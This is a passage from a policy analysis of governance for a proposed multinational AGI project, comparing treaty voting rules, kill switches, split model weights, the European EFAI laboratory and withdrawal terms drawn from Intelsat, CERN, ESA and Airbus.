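|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, or only companies | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Half companies, half countries | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Only countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |

In the top row, the United States has more than two thirds of the votes and can make major decisions alone. Companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points for this to happen if the 10% carried votes, but only 12 if it did not. The United States would also have this power on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. Amendments count as major decisions, so it could rewrite the treaty.

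If all equity counted towards the total, the American share would stay at 52%, and Washington would need another 14.7 points for a major decision. The other founders hold 15, which would bring the group to 67%, just over two thirds. If no country outside the founders had votes, any founder with more than about a third of a point could block the decision. The United States can therefore decide alone under one reading of the clause, but needs the support of nearly every founder under the other.

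The summary also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, whatever their equity. This second test would matter under either reading. The United States would need the agreement of five other founders, and any four could block it. The four chip countries could therefore block a major decision if all four voted against it.

MacAskill left this test out of the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the equity votes for major decisions. If governments signed the draft as it stands, allies might have no way to stop a major decision. The omission looks like an oversight, because he presents the draft as a fuller version of the summary, but it removes the only voting rule that reliably binds the United States.

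One reader objected online that the Five Eyes could pass major decisions against everyone else because they would hold 67% of the votes, but that is the combined share of all nine founders. If the eight allies divided their 15% equally, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%. Their share could exceed two thirds if companies bought most of the remaining equity, but they would still need a sixth founder to agree. The reader correctly noted that the United States could make ordinary decisions against the wishes of every other member, and doubted that China or Europe would accept this.

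The smallest founders might not have a seat on the board of governors, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get one. If the eight allies divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%. It would count as one of the nine founders in a major decision but would have no governor to argue its case.

Like the 1964 Intelsat agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Appointing the committee is not among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose the experts. The draft does not say what happens if members miss the deadline. Since Washington could veto any amendment, the temporary rules could last as long as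 it wanted.

Forethought would keep the voting shares fixed in the meantime because, after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, for example with digital citizens, and could take control if votes followed population. But fixed shares could become badly out of date, which makes the lack of a rule on the deadline more serious.

### Kill switches and split weights

A government that controls the project's data centres could ignore votes, so MacAskill also proposes kill switches there that the leaders of every founding state could use. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, which would be a much stronger power than its vote. Bostrom's version avoids this by requiring several countries to act together. MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse his switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own a fixed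 share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

He would also encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. He suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key so that a set number of parts can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Four founders could therefore prevent the United States and the other four from unlocking the weights, despite holding less than 15% of the equity between them.

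By the same arithmetic, six allies could unlock the weights without the United States, which Washington would probably notice. The United States could veto a vote to release the weights, but the allies could still decrypt them without a vote. An American negotiator might therefore ask for a rule that the American part is always needed. The allies could then block a release but not carry one out on their own. Whether split weights can protect a model running in a data centre is a separate technical question.

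The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the split weights. Without them and the founders' test, the allies would have little more than a minority share in the project and some data centres on their territory.

Splitting the weights also addresses an earlier criticism. A reader of the 2025 Intelsat report argued that a joint project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it a bad idea. In the comments under Forethought's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors replied that members could share encrypted pieces of the weights rather than all of them, and that a small membership and strict security rules would help. They added that some spread would be useful because it would reduce the concentration of power, and that countries inside a project would have less reason to build their own frontier models.

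### Against the alternatives

MacAskill compares the plan with three others, starting with a project run by the US government alone. He thinks a joint project would be more legitimate, make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely, and probably share more of the benefits. By pooling resources, it might also build a larger lead, which would allow pauses and reduce the pressure to develop dangerous weapons. However, it would be more bureaucratic and could fall behind or make incompetent decisions about safety, and more participants would make secrets harder to keep.

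A joint project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly, so it would face less pressure to race and have more time to deal with an AI that did not do what its makers intended. Governments might also protect it better from theft. But a single centre could concentrate power and slow innovation.

A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill thinks it less feasible, and fears concessions to authoritarian states and deadlock in the Security Council. Forethought's note on world government also argues against including every country, partly on the basis of a survey in 24 countries. In that survey, 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Even 31% is a lot of support for authoritarian rule among the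 people the project would represent.

On balance, MacAskill thinks the joint project is the best feasible option, but he is not confident. His main worries are that it would be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that rapid AI self-improvement would have limited effects, and that companies would make their AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

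In a reply, one reader challenged the comparison with private companies, arguing that power could become just as concentrated there, because one company might pull ahead of the rest, and the heads of the leading companies might all be Americans with similar views. This is a good point, but it supports a joint project only if the allies have real power inside it, so it also depends on the founders' test.

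Bostrom's 2025 paper raises more practical objections. He argues that a treaty would take longer to set up than a company, and that many governments would struggle to find the money. AI companies might also prefer running their own projects to doing contract work for an international one. Nor would such an organisation by itself prevent rival projects, just as Intelsat did not prevent the Soviet Union from setting up a competing satellite system. He concedes that governments might consider a joint project more dignified than a foreign company. They would also save on tax, because an American company's profits are taxed mainly in the United States, while a treaty could exempt each member's share.

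### Why Washington might agree

MacAskill lists several benefits for the United States. It would share the cost and have better access to foreign researchers, who might hesitate to help build AGI if it would leave one country dominant. American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project than a purely national one, especially under a president they disliked. The supplier countries could promise the project priority access to chips and could refuse to supply countries that broke the rules.

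The value of these gains depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect something like electricity or the internet, they would care mostly about sharing the cost. If they expect AI to transform the economy within a year or two, they would give up much more for these gains, and the allies would also be readier to take extreme measures. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur.

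Another reader raised the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The reader argued that it failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun, and that the United States and China are already racing to build AGI. This comparison is most damaging to a plan that needs China's participation. MacAskill's plan needs only nine allied governments, though he would still have to explain how the project could have a monopoly with China outside it.

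### Whether the allies' threats would work

He also suggests threats that allies could make if the United States preferred to go alone. The most plausible is to withhold ASML's chip-making machines. But a Dutch ban on sales only to the United States would do little, because TSMC makes chips for American companies mainly in Taiwan. The Dutch would have to stop supplying TSMC as well, which would cut off every other ally. The machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate with export controls.

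Timing weakens the threat further. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing factories would keep running for some time, and the chips already in American data centres would be unaffected. MacAskill says extreme threats become believable when governments think AGI is near, but by then the United States might already own the chips it needs. A cutoff would do the most damage years earlier, when a Dutch government would find it hardest to justify to voters or to ASML's shareholders.

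The other threats are weaker still:

- Selling the equipment to China instead would help the country whose progress most worries the other allies.
- A ban on citizens working for American AI projects would be hard to enforce against researchers who already live in California.
- Closing markets to American AI would hurt the allies' own users, much as the June cut-off did. Germany and the Netherlands would normally need the rest of the European Union to join in.
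- Cyber attacks or strikes on data centres are hardly credible from countries that depend on the United States for their defence.

Allies could also threaten to build a rival project, an idea that European governments dropped in the Intelsat talks. MacAskill suggests a cheaper version in which allied countries buy as many chips as they can and agree to use them only in a joint project. This seems more promising than an embargo because the allies would have the chips even if Washington ignored them. However, the chips would still come from American designers under American export rules.

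MacAskill replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still control most of what happens. That argument is reasonable for a share of the profits and a minority of the votes, but less convincing for the founders' test, the kill switches and the split weights, which would stop Washington from taking over the project.

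Supplier countries would also lose some of their leverage by joining. In its note on world government, Forethought says that outsiders could restrain a leading country by threatening to withhold chip-making components, and that this becomes less likely once a consortium includes the whole supply chain. The draft has no clause letting supplier countries suspend deliveries if the United States ignored the founders' decisions, but a Dutch negotiator could ask for one.

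## European plans for a joint AI lab without the United States

Dutch negotiators would have more leverage in such talks if the Netherlands had another project to join, and European governments have started one. At a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment.

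President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired the summit. Ursula von der Leyen said there that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Two days earlier in Brussels, she had admitted that Europe might be behind in building frontier models. If Europe relied on foreign AI, she said, "our progress will be at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

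### Seven governments, a consortium and a company

The Lebanese news site Libnanews gives the fullest account of the structure. The states will form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form for joint digital projects, and pool their computing capacity in it. The consortium will be the shareholder of a separate non-profit European company, which will run the laboratory, hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

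An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research themes and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members are researchers and entrepreneurs, including Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich. They represent themselves, not a government or employer.

This arrangement protects scientists from political interference, but it also gives governments less direct control over the laboratory's decisions. If Finland considered a planned training run dangerous, it would have to persuade the other members of the consortium, and the consortium would then have to act as the company's shareholder. This would be a slow way to stop the run. The founders could avoid the problem by listing in the articles of association the decisions that need the consortium's approval, such as training above a set size or releasing weights.

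The states may have more direct control because they own the computers. If each one could withdraw its computing hours from a project it disliked, every large contributor would have something close to a veto. Committing the hours in advance would take away that power but let the laboratory plan with confidence. The founders have not announced which arrangement they prefer.

### What EU law fixes for the consortium

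The rules for European Digital Infrastructure Consortia (EDICs) come from the EU's 2022 decision on its digital policy programme for 2030. At least three member states must take part, and the Commission must approve the statutes before the consortium can be set up. The main body is an assembly of members, which adopts the budget and appoints a director.

The 2022 decision does not set a voting formula, so the members write their own into the statutes. With one vote each, any four of EFAI's seven founders could pass an ordinary decision, and any three could block one that needed a two-thirds majority. The members could instead weight votes by the computing time each state provides. If France and Germany together supplied 60% of it, they could pass ordinary decisions against the other five.

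The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that receive money from EU programmes it manages itself. EFAI is supposed to use European computing capacity as well as national machines, and the Commission has promised to help with the allocation. If the veto also covers projects that use this European capacity, the Commission could stop some that all seven governments support.

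The consortium's seat must be in a member state that contributes to it. The company also needs a seat, and the founders could place it in a different country so that two governments each host one of the bodies in return for their contributions. Each body would also be subject to the law of the country where it has its seat.

A member's liability for the consortium's debts is limited to its contribution unless the statutes provide for more, and the EU is not liable at all. This limit makes it easier for a small state like Luxembourg to join. But someone harmed by one of the laboratory's models would sue a non-profit company whose shareholder might have few assets except computing time.

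Other EU countries can join an EDIC at any time on fair and reasonable terms, which the statutes must specify. The statutes may also admit non-EU countries, international organisations and companies, but the EU states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the others contribute. If admitted, Britain would have a vote in EFAI's assembly, but it could not outvote the EU members even if it supplied half of the computing time. All seven founders are EU members, so this limit will become an urgent issue only if a country like Britain or Canada applies.

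European governments have already used this legal form for AI in ALT-EDIC, through which they are building a common infrastructure for language technologies, according to France's Ministère de la Culture. ALT-EDIC is a useful precedent for sharing tools, but less useful for a consortium that will own a laboratory and have to decide which experiments are too dangerous.

### A billion euros and 11,400 chips

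The Élysée values the resources for EFAI's first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. Libnanews lists the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz, among several founding partners. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole private commitment, given as more than €800 million, to those two companies.

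Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls the billion "initial funding", but the companies will provide a mix of cash, computing time and engineering support, in proportions they have not disclosed. A company that contributes goods or services appears to give more if it prices them higher, much as the Airbus partners gained by raising the prices of their parts. EFAI will need an independent valuation of these contributions, especially if they ever bring votes or privileged access to results.

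The seven governments are also considering whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU is the type of chip developers use to train AI, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for an hour. This would equal about 11,400 chips running constantly. If each chip performed a million billion calculations a second, EFAI would need nearly three years of its entire allowance to reach 10²⁷ calculations, the level at which MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission for a training run. EFAI would therefore struggle to build the kind of model that worries him using its public compute alone.

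The GPU-hours may also be scattered across national sites. If each of the seven states gave an equal share from a single site, each site would provide about 14 million GPU-hours a year, enough to run 10,000 chips for about 60 days. A site with only 1,600 chips would have to run them all year to supply the same amount, and would be much less useful for a large experiment. Libnanews notes that the offer's value depends on whether the laboratory can group enough processors together. The founders have not said which sites will take part or how many hours each state will give.

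AMD's role complicates the claim to sovereignty, because American export controls cover its chips as well as Nvidia's. A laboratory that can use both makers' chips is less dependent on either company, but it is just as dependent on the US Commerce Department, which administers those controls.

### Research beyond chatbots

EFAI plans to study models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. A model of the physical world predicts how a scene will change after an action, which would help a robot plan its movements. The founders chose work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. The laboratory is due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

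France, Germany and the Commission had earlier announced a European Frontier AI Initiative, also a non-profit, to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which also designed a CERN for AI, reviewed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative*. CFG wanted both technical and political people on the board and fewer decisions made by consensus, which it blamed for problems in earlier European ventures. As in its CERN for AI, it also wanted partners from outside the EU. This advice applies equally well to EFAI.

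A fixed five-year budget may not keep up with the cost of developing frontier models, which CFG estimated was growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs €100 million in the first year would cost €15 billion in the fifth. EFAI can avoid these rising costs if its researchers find cheaper methods or work on smaller models. But if they find a promising method that has to be scaled up, they will need new money, and whoever provides it will be able to ask for control.

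The founders want open science but also want to create companies from some of the results. They have not decided how to license results, models or model weights. A licence that let anyone use a model would suit universities but give the member states no privileged access. Exclusive rights would make a start-up more attractive to investors, but taxpayers in seven countries would have financed a private advantage. The company that chooses the projects might end up deciding case by case unless the consortium reserves these decisions for itself.

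EFAI's programme would not quickly replace an American model that Washington switched off. Other European projects are better suited to that task. The Commission has chosen EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters for all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. At the Paris summit, Mistral and ASML also promised to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Companies do the building in these projects, and governments influence them mainly as funders, customers and regulators. Governments would own the EFAI laboratory, but they might not get a usable model from it for years.

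### Leicht's $500 billion alternative

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, published his plan in June 2026, just after the US government's order shut down Fable 5. Leicht complained that the Commission had watered down its frontier AI initiative. He thinks searching for new kinds of model, including models of the physical world, is a reasonable small bet but a poor basis for independence, because American companies with far more chips will probably find any better method first.

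He would use the methods that have already produced frontier models, and pay what they cost. He gives a rough total of $500 billion over four years, made up of the following items:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep public support, such as cheaper electricity and payments to host regions | 80 |
| Staff, including about 3,000 technical employees | 65 |
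| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers and taking over public ones until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Grid improvements, power generation and energy | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says his chip and data-centre figures may be wrong by a lot, though he expects them to be the right order of magnitude. The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly 260 times as many as EFAI's proposed allowance would keep in use. Governments would pay most of the cost at first, own the resulting company and perhaps sell part of it later.

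Leicht proposes the EU, Canada and Australia as founding members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation to join, but he doubts they would reliably do so because they depend on the United States for security. He expects Washington to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they leave. Other countries could buy guaranteed access in a tier below membership, without full voting rights.

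To hold the group together, Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance and forfeit their contributions if they withdraw too early. A state that had paid $20 billion would hesitate to accept an American offer. It would also hesitate to leave over safety, which is a serious defect because the threat to leave is often a small member's main source of influence. BAE, by contrast, could sell its Airbus stake when it lost confidence in the project. Leicht's members would need a veto over dangerous decisions, or an exception to the penalty, before they gave up that freedom.

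### Control without a voting formula

Leicht wants a laboratory organised like a private company, with a founding group of about seven people from different member countries. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior official with the rank of minister or state secretary, supported by a team of AI policy experts. Each czar would warn the laboratory when it was about to cross their government's firm limits, and warn their government when it was close to obstructing the laboratory's work.

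Good liaison would solve many problems, particularly in a council where few ministers understood the technology. But Leicht does not give the czars a vote or the power to stop a training run. His plan has no procedure for settling a dispute between a czar and the founders, for example over a safety limit that the German czar declared non-negotiable. He also leaves open how votes would be divided among the states and who could dismiss the founders. He expects hard bargaining over where to put the laboratory, and would spread it over several cities, partly so that no single jurisdiction could endanger the whole project.

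The project would also depend on American goods while it worked toward independence from the United States. It would buy Nvidia chips, and it would buy American AI agents to write code until it had its own. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to protect the chip supply. If Washington stopped chip sales, the members would withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that American AI companies need. He thinks this is more promising than the usual threats because the members would ask only to keep buying chips, and because Nvidia would lobby for them in Washington.

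Asking for so little makes the threat more believable, but this embargo would take effect as slowly as the one MacAskill suggests and eventually interrupt the project's own supply of Nvidia chips. His idea of buying chips early would protect the project better.

Leicht says some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that it could never work, and he concludes that in the real world "none of this will happen". But EFAI's founders could easily adopt his idea of czars. Each government could appoint one before the laboratory opens in 2027, and the company's articles could let any three of the seven czars suspend a training run until the consortium has voted.

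## The same AI decisions under each voting rule

A right to suspend a training run until the members vote is of little use if one member can decide the vote. This section compares the older institutions' voting rules by applying them to a hypothetical consortium of nine states, in which the United States pays 52%, its share in MacAskill's plan, and eight allies pay 6% each. The members have to decide whether to stop a training run already under way, whether to release a model's weights to the public, and whether to admit a tenth member.

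### Nine members and three decisions

Nobody wrote the old rules with AI in mind, so applying them takes some judgement.

**Intelsat, 1964.** Votes follow payment. The United States could stop a run alone, because cancelling work the committee has already approved is not on the list of matters that needed 12.5 points from other members, in the text published by the UK Foreign Office. Releasing weights is more like a launch, which is on the list, because neither can be undone. It would need 64.5 points, as would the financial terms for a new member, which are also listed. The United States and two allies have 64 points, half a point too few.

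**Intelsat, 1973.** The cap cuts the American vote to 40% and raises each ally's by 1.5 points to 7.5%. *Article IX*, in the copy held by the Japanese space agency JAXA, gives the Board two ways to reach a decision. It would need either the United States and four allies, with 70% of the votes, or any six of the nine governors. The members would not vote on admitting a tenth, because the preamble of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened investment to any state in the International Telecommunication Union.

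**CERN.** The Convention sets no special majority for halting work inside an approved programme, so a simple majority would be enough. If the halt changed the programme's definition, it would need six of the nine members. The consortium would publish model weights without a vote because the Convention requires publication, and members could keep them secret only by amending the treaty, which takes all nine. Admitting a new member also takes all nine, by secret ballot, so a state could block a newcomer without identifying itself.

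**ESA.** If the United States and five allies have joined the programme training the model and pay in the same proportions as before, the American share is 52 ÷ 82, or 63%. Under the Convention as printed in the UK Treaty Series (1981), cancelling a programme takes two thirds of the participants, who must also pay two thirds of the money. The closest rule on releasing the model is in JAXA's copy of the Convention, which has two thirds of all members decide the conditions for sending technology outside their territories.

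**Airbus.** Every partner has to agree. At Airbus itself, this applied to the large partners. British Aerospace's successor, with a 20% share, could veto any strategic decision, according to a report on the EADS merger republished by vLex. The table also gives a veto to a partner with a 6% share, which the founders of an AI consortium might well refuse to do.

| Rule | Stop a training run | Release the weights | Admit a tenth member |
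|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964 | US alone can pass or block | US and three allies can pass; US, or any six allies, can block | As for release, voting on the terms of entry |
| Intelsat 1973 | US and four allies, or any six allies, can pass; US and three allies, or any five allies, can block | As for stopping | No vote, any eligible state may join |
| CERN | Any five can pass or block | Released without a vote; any one state can prevent secrecy | All nine must agree |
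| ESA | US and three participating allies can pass; US, or any three participating allies, can block | Any six can pass; any four can block | All nine must agree |
| Airbus | All nine must agree | All nine must agree | All nine must agree |

The allies can stop a run against American wishes only under the 1973 rules, with six votes, or under CERN's, with five. The voting rule in the Council of the EU would give the same result as the 1973 one. As Forethought describes it, a proposal from the Commission needs the support of 55% of the member states with 65% of the population, and blocking it takes at least four states. If money replaced population, the United States and four allies could pass a decision in this consortium, and so could any six allies. Both rules were meant to prevent a few large members from vetoing everything.

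The votes needed for a halt also depend on whether it counts as a procedural or substantive question. On Intelsat's Board, procedural questions needed only a simple majority of governors, with one vote each, and the chairman ruled on which questions were procedural. If he ruled that a two-week pause was procedural, five allies could order it, and the United States would need six of the nine governors to overturn his ruling. An AI consortium's treaty should therefore state whether a pause is procedural or substantive.

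Admitting a member also changes the voting shares for every later decision. Under the 1964 rules, a tenth member with 6% would reduce the American share to 52% × 0.94 = 48.9%. The United States would lose its majority, so it would have a good reason to block the new member whatever it thought of the country.

### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote makes a difference. It is the share of all possible coalitions of the other members that would lose without that member and win with it. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made the method known in 1965 by applying it to the county board of Nassau, near New York City. The board's members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, but one of them could not pass it with only the three smallest. The member with 21 votes therefore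 had no voting power, and neither did the two members with 2 votes each.

In the imagined consortium, each member faces 2⁸ = 256 possible coalitions of the other eight. Under a simple majority weighted by payment, any group that includes the United States has at least 52% of the votes, and any group without it has at most 48%. The American vote is therefore decisive in all 256 cases. No ally's vote is ever decisive, so the allies have no voting power even though they pay 48% of the bill.

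The 1964 rule for listed matters gives them a little. An ally's vote is decisive only when the United States and exactly two of the other seven allies are in favour. There are 21 ways to choose those two, so the index is 21 ÷ 256, or 8%. The same count for the other rules gives these results:

| Rule | United States (%) | Each ally (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, votes by payment | 100 | 0 |
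| Intelsat 1964, listed matters | 86 | 8 |
| The same, once the margin falls to 8.5 points | 96 | 3 |
| Intelsat 1973 | 49 | 22 |
| CERN, simple majority | 27 | 27 |
| ESA, cancelling a programme (participants only) | 50 | 19 |
| Airbus, unanimity | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The figures in a row need not add up to 100, because several members can be decisive in the same vote.

Cutting the American share to just under half would change very little. If the tenth member joined and the American share fell to 48.9%, the other nine could outvote the United States on ordinary matters, but only if they all voted together. The American vote would still decide the outcome in 510 of the 512 ways the other nine could vote. A higher threshold, a cap or a second majority counted by states would help the allies more.

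The index is weak here because it treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies who share a currency, a border or an enemy tend to vote together. Six allies who always voted together could block any listed decision under the 1964 rules. Such a bloc might not last, however. Forethought notes that Britain insisted in the Intelsat talks that European countries be free to vote separately.

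The last row shows the other weakness. Under unanimity each member scores 0.4%, which suggests that nobody has any power, although each member can block any decision. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring the power to prevent a decision separately from the power to bring one about. Under unanimity each member has complete power to prevent a decision and almost no power to bring one about. For a dangerous training run, what matters is which of these powers a worried member needs.

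### Approving each stage or approving a halt

The effect of a voting rule depends on what happens if the members do not decide. Suppose nine members vote equally and need two thirds, or six votes, to decide. If a training run needs their approval at every stage, four worried members can halt it by voting no. If the run continues until six members vote to halt it, the same four cannot stop it on their own, and any four who want to continue can keep it going.

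Once a project had begun, Airbus seems to have needed unanimity to stop it. An encyclopedia entry, *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie*, quotes a remark contrasting Airbus with a project that depended on the agreement of all the partners. At Airbus, "they all had to be unanimous to stop us". The partners found it hard to launch an aircraft and then hard to cancel one. The difficulty of cancelling reassures airlines, but the same rule would be bad for an AI model that turned out to be dangerous halfway through training.

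Under ESA's rules, starting a new phase of an optional programme needs the same double majority as cancelling the programme, so without that majority the current phase continues and a new one does not start. In the imagined consortium, any three participating allies could therefore block the next phase but not stop the current one. The states that want to go on may still agree on a way to finish the model without them, and those who leave would save some money.

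ESA's compulsory programme is easier to start than to change. Approval takes a majority of all members, which is five of nine in this case, but changing that decision takes a two-thirds majority.

Delaying a vote leaves the status quo in place, just as a default does. CERN's Council can hold an emergency session if its president or five member states ask for one, normally with ten days' notice. The president may waive the notice when a matter is extremely urgent, but any member can insist on receiving the documents for a decision at least seven days in advance. In an AI consortium with these rules, a single state could keep a run going for a week after eight others had asked to stop it.

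There is a reasonable case against requiring approval at every stage. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a week's wait would cost about $34 million, and a member could threaten a delay to win a contract or a lower contribution. Founders could limit this by fixing the stages in advance and setting a test for each, so that a member who voted no would have to cite a test result.

The World Trade Organization limits bargaining in another way. Forethought reports that rulings in WTO trade disputes take effect unless all the members agree to reject them, which the winning side has no reason to do. An AI consortium could treat a halt ordered by its safety testers the same way. The run would stay suspended unless all nine members voted to resume it, so one worried state could keep it suspended. If that seemed too strict, the founders could require seven votes instead of nine.

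### Votes and actual influence

In practice, international organisations rarely vote. According to Forethought's survey, the World Bank and the executive board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) look for consensus and seldom hold formal votes. The arithmetic above may therefore be of little practical use.

At the IMF, voting shares seem to matter even when the board decides by consensus. Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota, which is based on the size and openness of its economy. Changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only member with more than 15%. Forethought's survey describes the American share as too large, those of China and Europe as too small, and reform as blocked by this threshold. Consensus on the board has not given the underrepresented members the larger shares that a vote would have denied them.

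The legal scholar Stephen Zamora argued in 1980 that agencies with weighted votes also worked with the most consensus. He attributed this to narrow tasks that threatened no member, objective criteria for decisions, and very competent staff. According to the survey, however, his article is old and has no statistics. If he was right, an AI consortium should expect more contested votes than the IMF, because its work could threaten its members and they would have few agreed criteria for what is too dangerous.

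A habit of consensus is also different from a rule that requires it. The same survey cites a study of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, who rated problem-solving lower where the rules required consensus. The delegates were rating their own organisations, so their answers may partly reflect frustration with slow meetings, but they are still a reason to let members vote when talks fail.

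According to Australian Aviation's *EADS approves corporate overhaul* (2013), EADS shareholders ended a pact that year that had given France, Germany and Spain vetoes on strategic decisions. The article reports that the company's leaders called this "emancipation" from political influence.

These few cases tentatively suggest that formal votes are a fairly good guide to who can block a decision. They are probably a poorer guide to who will get the decision they want, because members settle most matters by consensus. This matters for the allies because they mainly want the rules to let them block things. The fusion project ITER has a similar split of payments, with the EU holding 45.6% of the votes and six other members 9.1% each. Its members must agree unanimously on the budget, the choice of director and the admission of new members, so the EU's larger share gives it no advantage on those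 matters.

### Data centres, chips and staff

Under CERN's rules the eight allies could vote to stop a run in a data centre in Texas, but the run would end only if the operator obeyed. The US government could order the operator to stop the run without asking the council. If the data centre were in Canada, the Canadian government would have that power, even though its 6% share could not change the result of a simple majority vote weighted by payment. Members that want a reliable way to halt a run may therefore bargain harder over the site than over the votes.

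A supplier's power depends on how often the others need its product. Doyle reported for FlightGlobal, when the single Airbus company was being negotiated, that BAE had secured a binding contract to keep designing and producing the wings. BAE was also believed to want a veto on closing Airbus sites in Britain. Airbus needed new wings for every aircraft, so the contract gave BAE influence for as long as production lasted. The chip countries would have no such influence over a training run that had already begun, because chips already delivered would keep working.

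Staff are harder to control with a vote. At CERN the Council appoints and dismisses staff on the recommendation of the Director-General, so it can turn down a candidate but cannot choose its own. An AI consortium with the same rule would depend on its director to hire people who would report a problem. If the staff were on loan from an American laboratory, the consortium would depend even more on that laboratory, which could recall them and, without a vote, stop a training run that needs engineers every day.

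## Leaving, being expelled and losing access

Founding treaties usually let a state withdraw and let the other members expel one that breaks the rules. They rarely cover a member that recalls its engineers without leaving the project. A government or a customer can also lose access to the technology without withdrawing or being expelled, as happened to the foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

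### Withdrawal and expulsion at CERN and ESA

Members of CERN and ESA may leave without giving a reason. The two Conventions have similar rules:

| | CERN | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest withdrawal | Seven years after the Convention came into force in 1954 | Six years after it came into force in 1980 |
| End of membership | End of the financial year after the one in which the state gave notice | The same |
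| What a leaver owes | Contributions until it leaves, subject to the terms of the programmes it joined | Contributions until it leaves, its share of contracts already placed, and compensation for agency property lost on its territory |
| Expulsion | For failing to meet its obligations, by two thirds of all members (17 of 25) | Same reason and majority (16 of 23) |

A state that gives notice at any time in 2027 remains a member until the end of 2028. The other members therefore have at least a year to adjust their budget. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both largely to save money, and Spain rejoined in 1983. Austria's science minister announced in May 2009 that his country would leave too, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

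ESA's Convention is more exact about money. A state that leaves must still pay its share of unpaid contracts under budgets that the members had approved by the time it gave notice, even if the bills arrive after it has left. If it pays 6% of a programme with €400 million in such contracts, it owes €24 million. If it hosts ESA buildings, it must also compensate the agency for property lost there, unless the two agree that ESA may stay. For Germany, that would include the control centre in Darmstadt.

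A state that leaves ESA keeps the rights it acquired before its exit. If an AI consortium adopted the same clause, a state could leave and go on using every model it had received. ESA also applies its withdrawal terms to a member it expels, so a state expelled for leaking technology would keep the same rights as one that left willingly. Neither organisation has ever expelled a member.

When votes are proportional to payment, a two-thirds expulsion rule can favor the largest contributor. In the imagined consortium where the United States holds 52% of the votes, it could expel any ally with the help of three others, but the eight allies together could not expel it.

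Neither Convention has a general procedure for suspending a member, apart from the loss of votes for unpaid contributions. An AI consortium would need one, because members who suspected a state of copying model weights would want to cut its access the same day and examine the evidence afterwards. The suspension should lapse after a month or so unless the members confirm it. Otherwise, the largest payer could use it to in effect expel a state without a vote.

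### Britain and the Galileo signal

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone with a phone can use its open signal, but only governments and the users they authorise, such as armed forces and police, can use its encrypted signal, which is harder to jam or fake. Britain contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo as an EU member, and the British firm Surrey Satellite Technology built the navigation payloads for most of the satellites.

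After Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the EU, the Commission began to exclude British firms from new security-related contracts. The EU reserved this work for its members under rules that Britain had helped to make. British firms lost contracts even though Britain remained a full, paying member until January 2020. Britain also belonged to ESA, which buys the satellites on the EU's behalf, but ESA membership gave British firms no right to the work.

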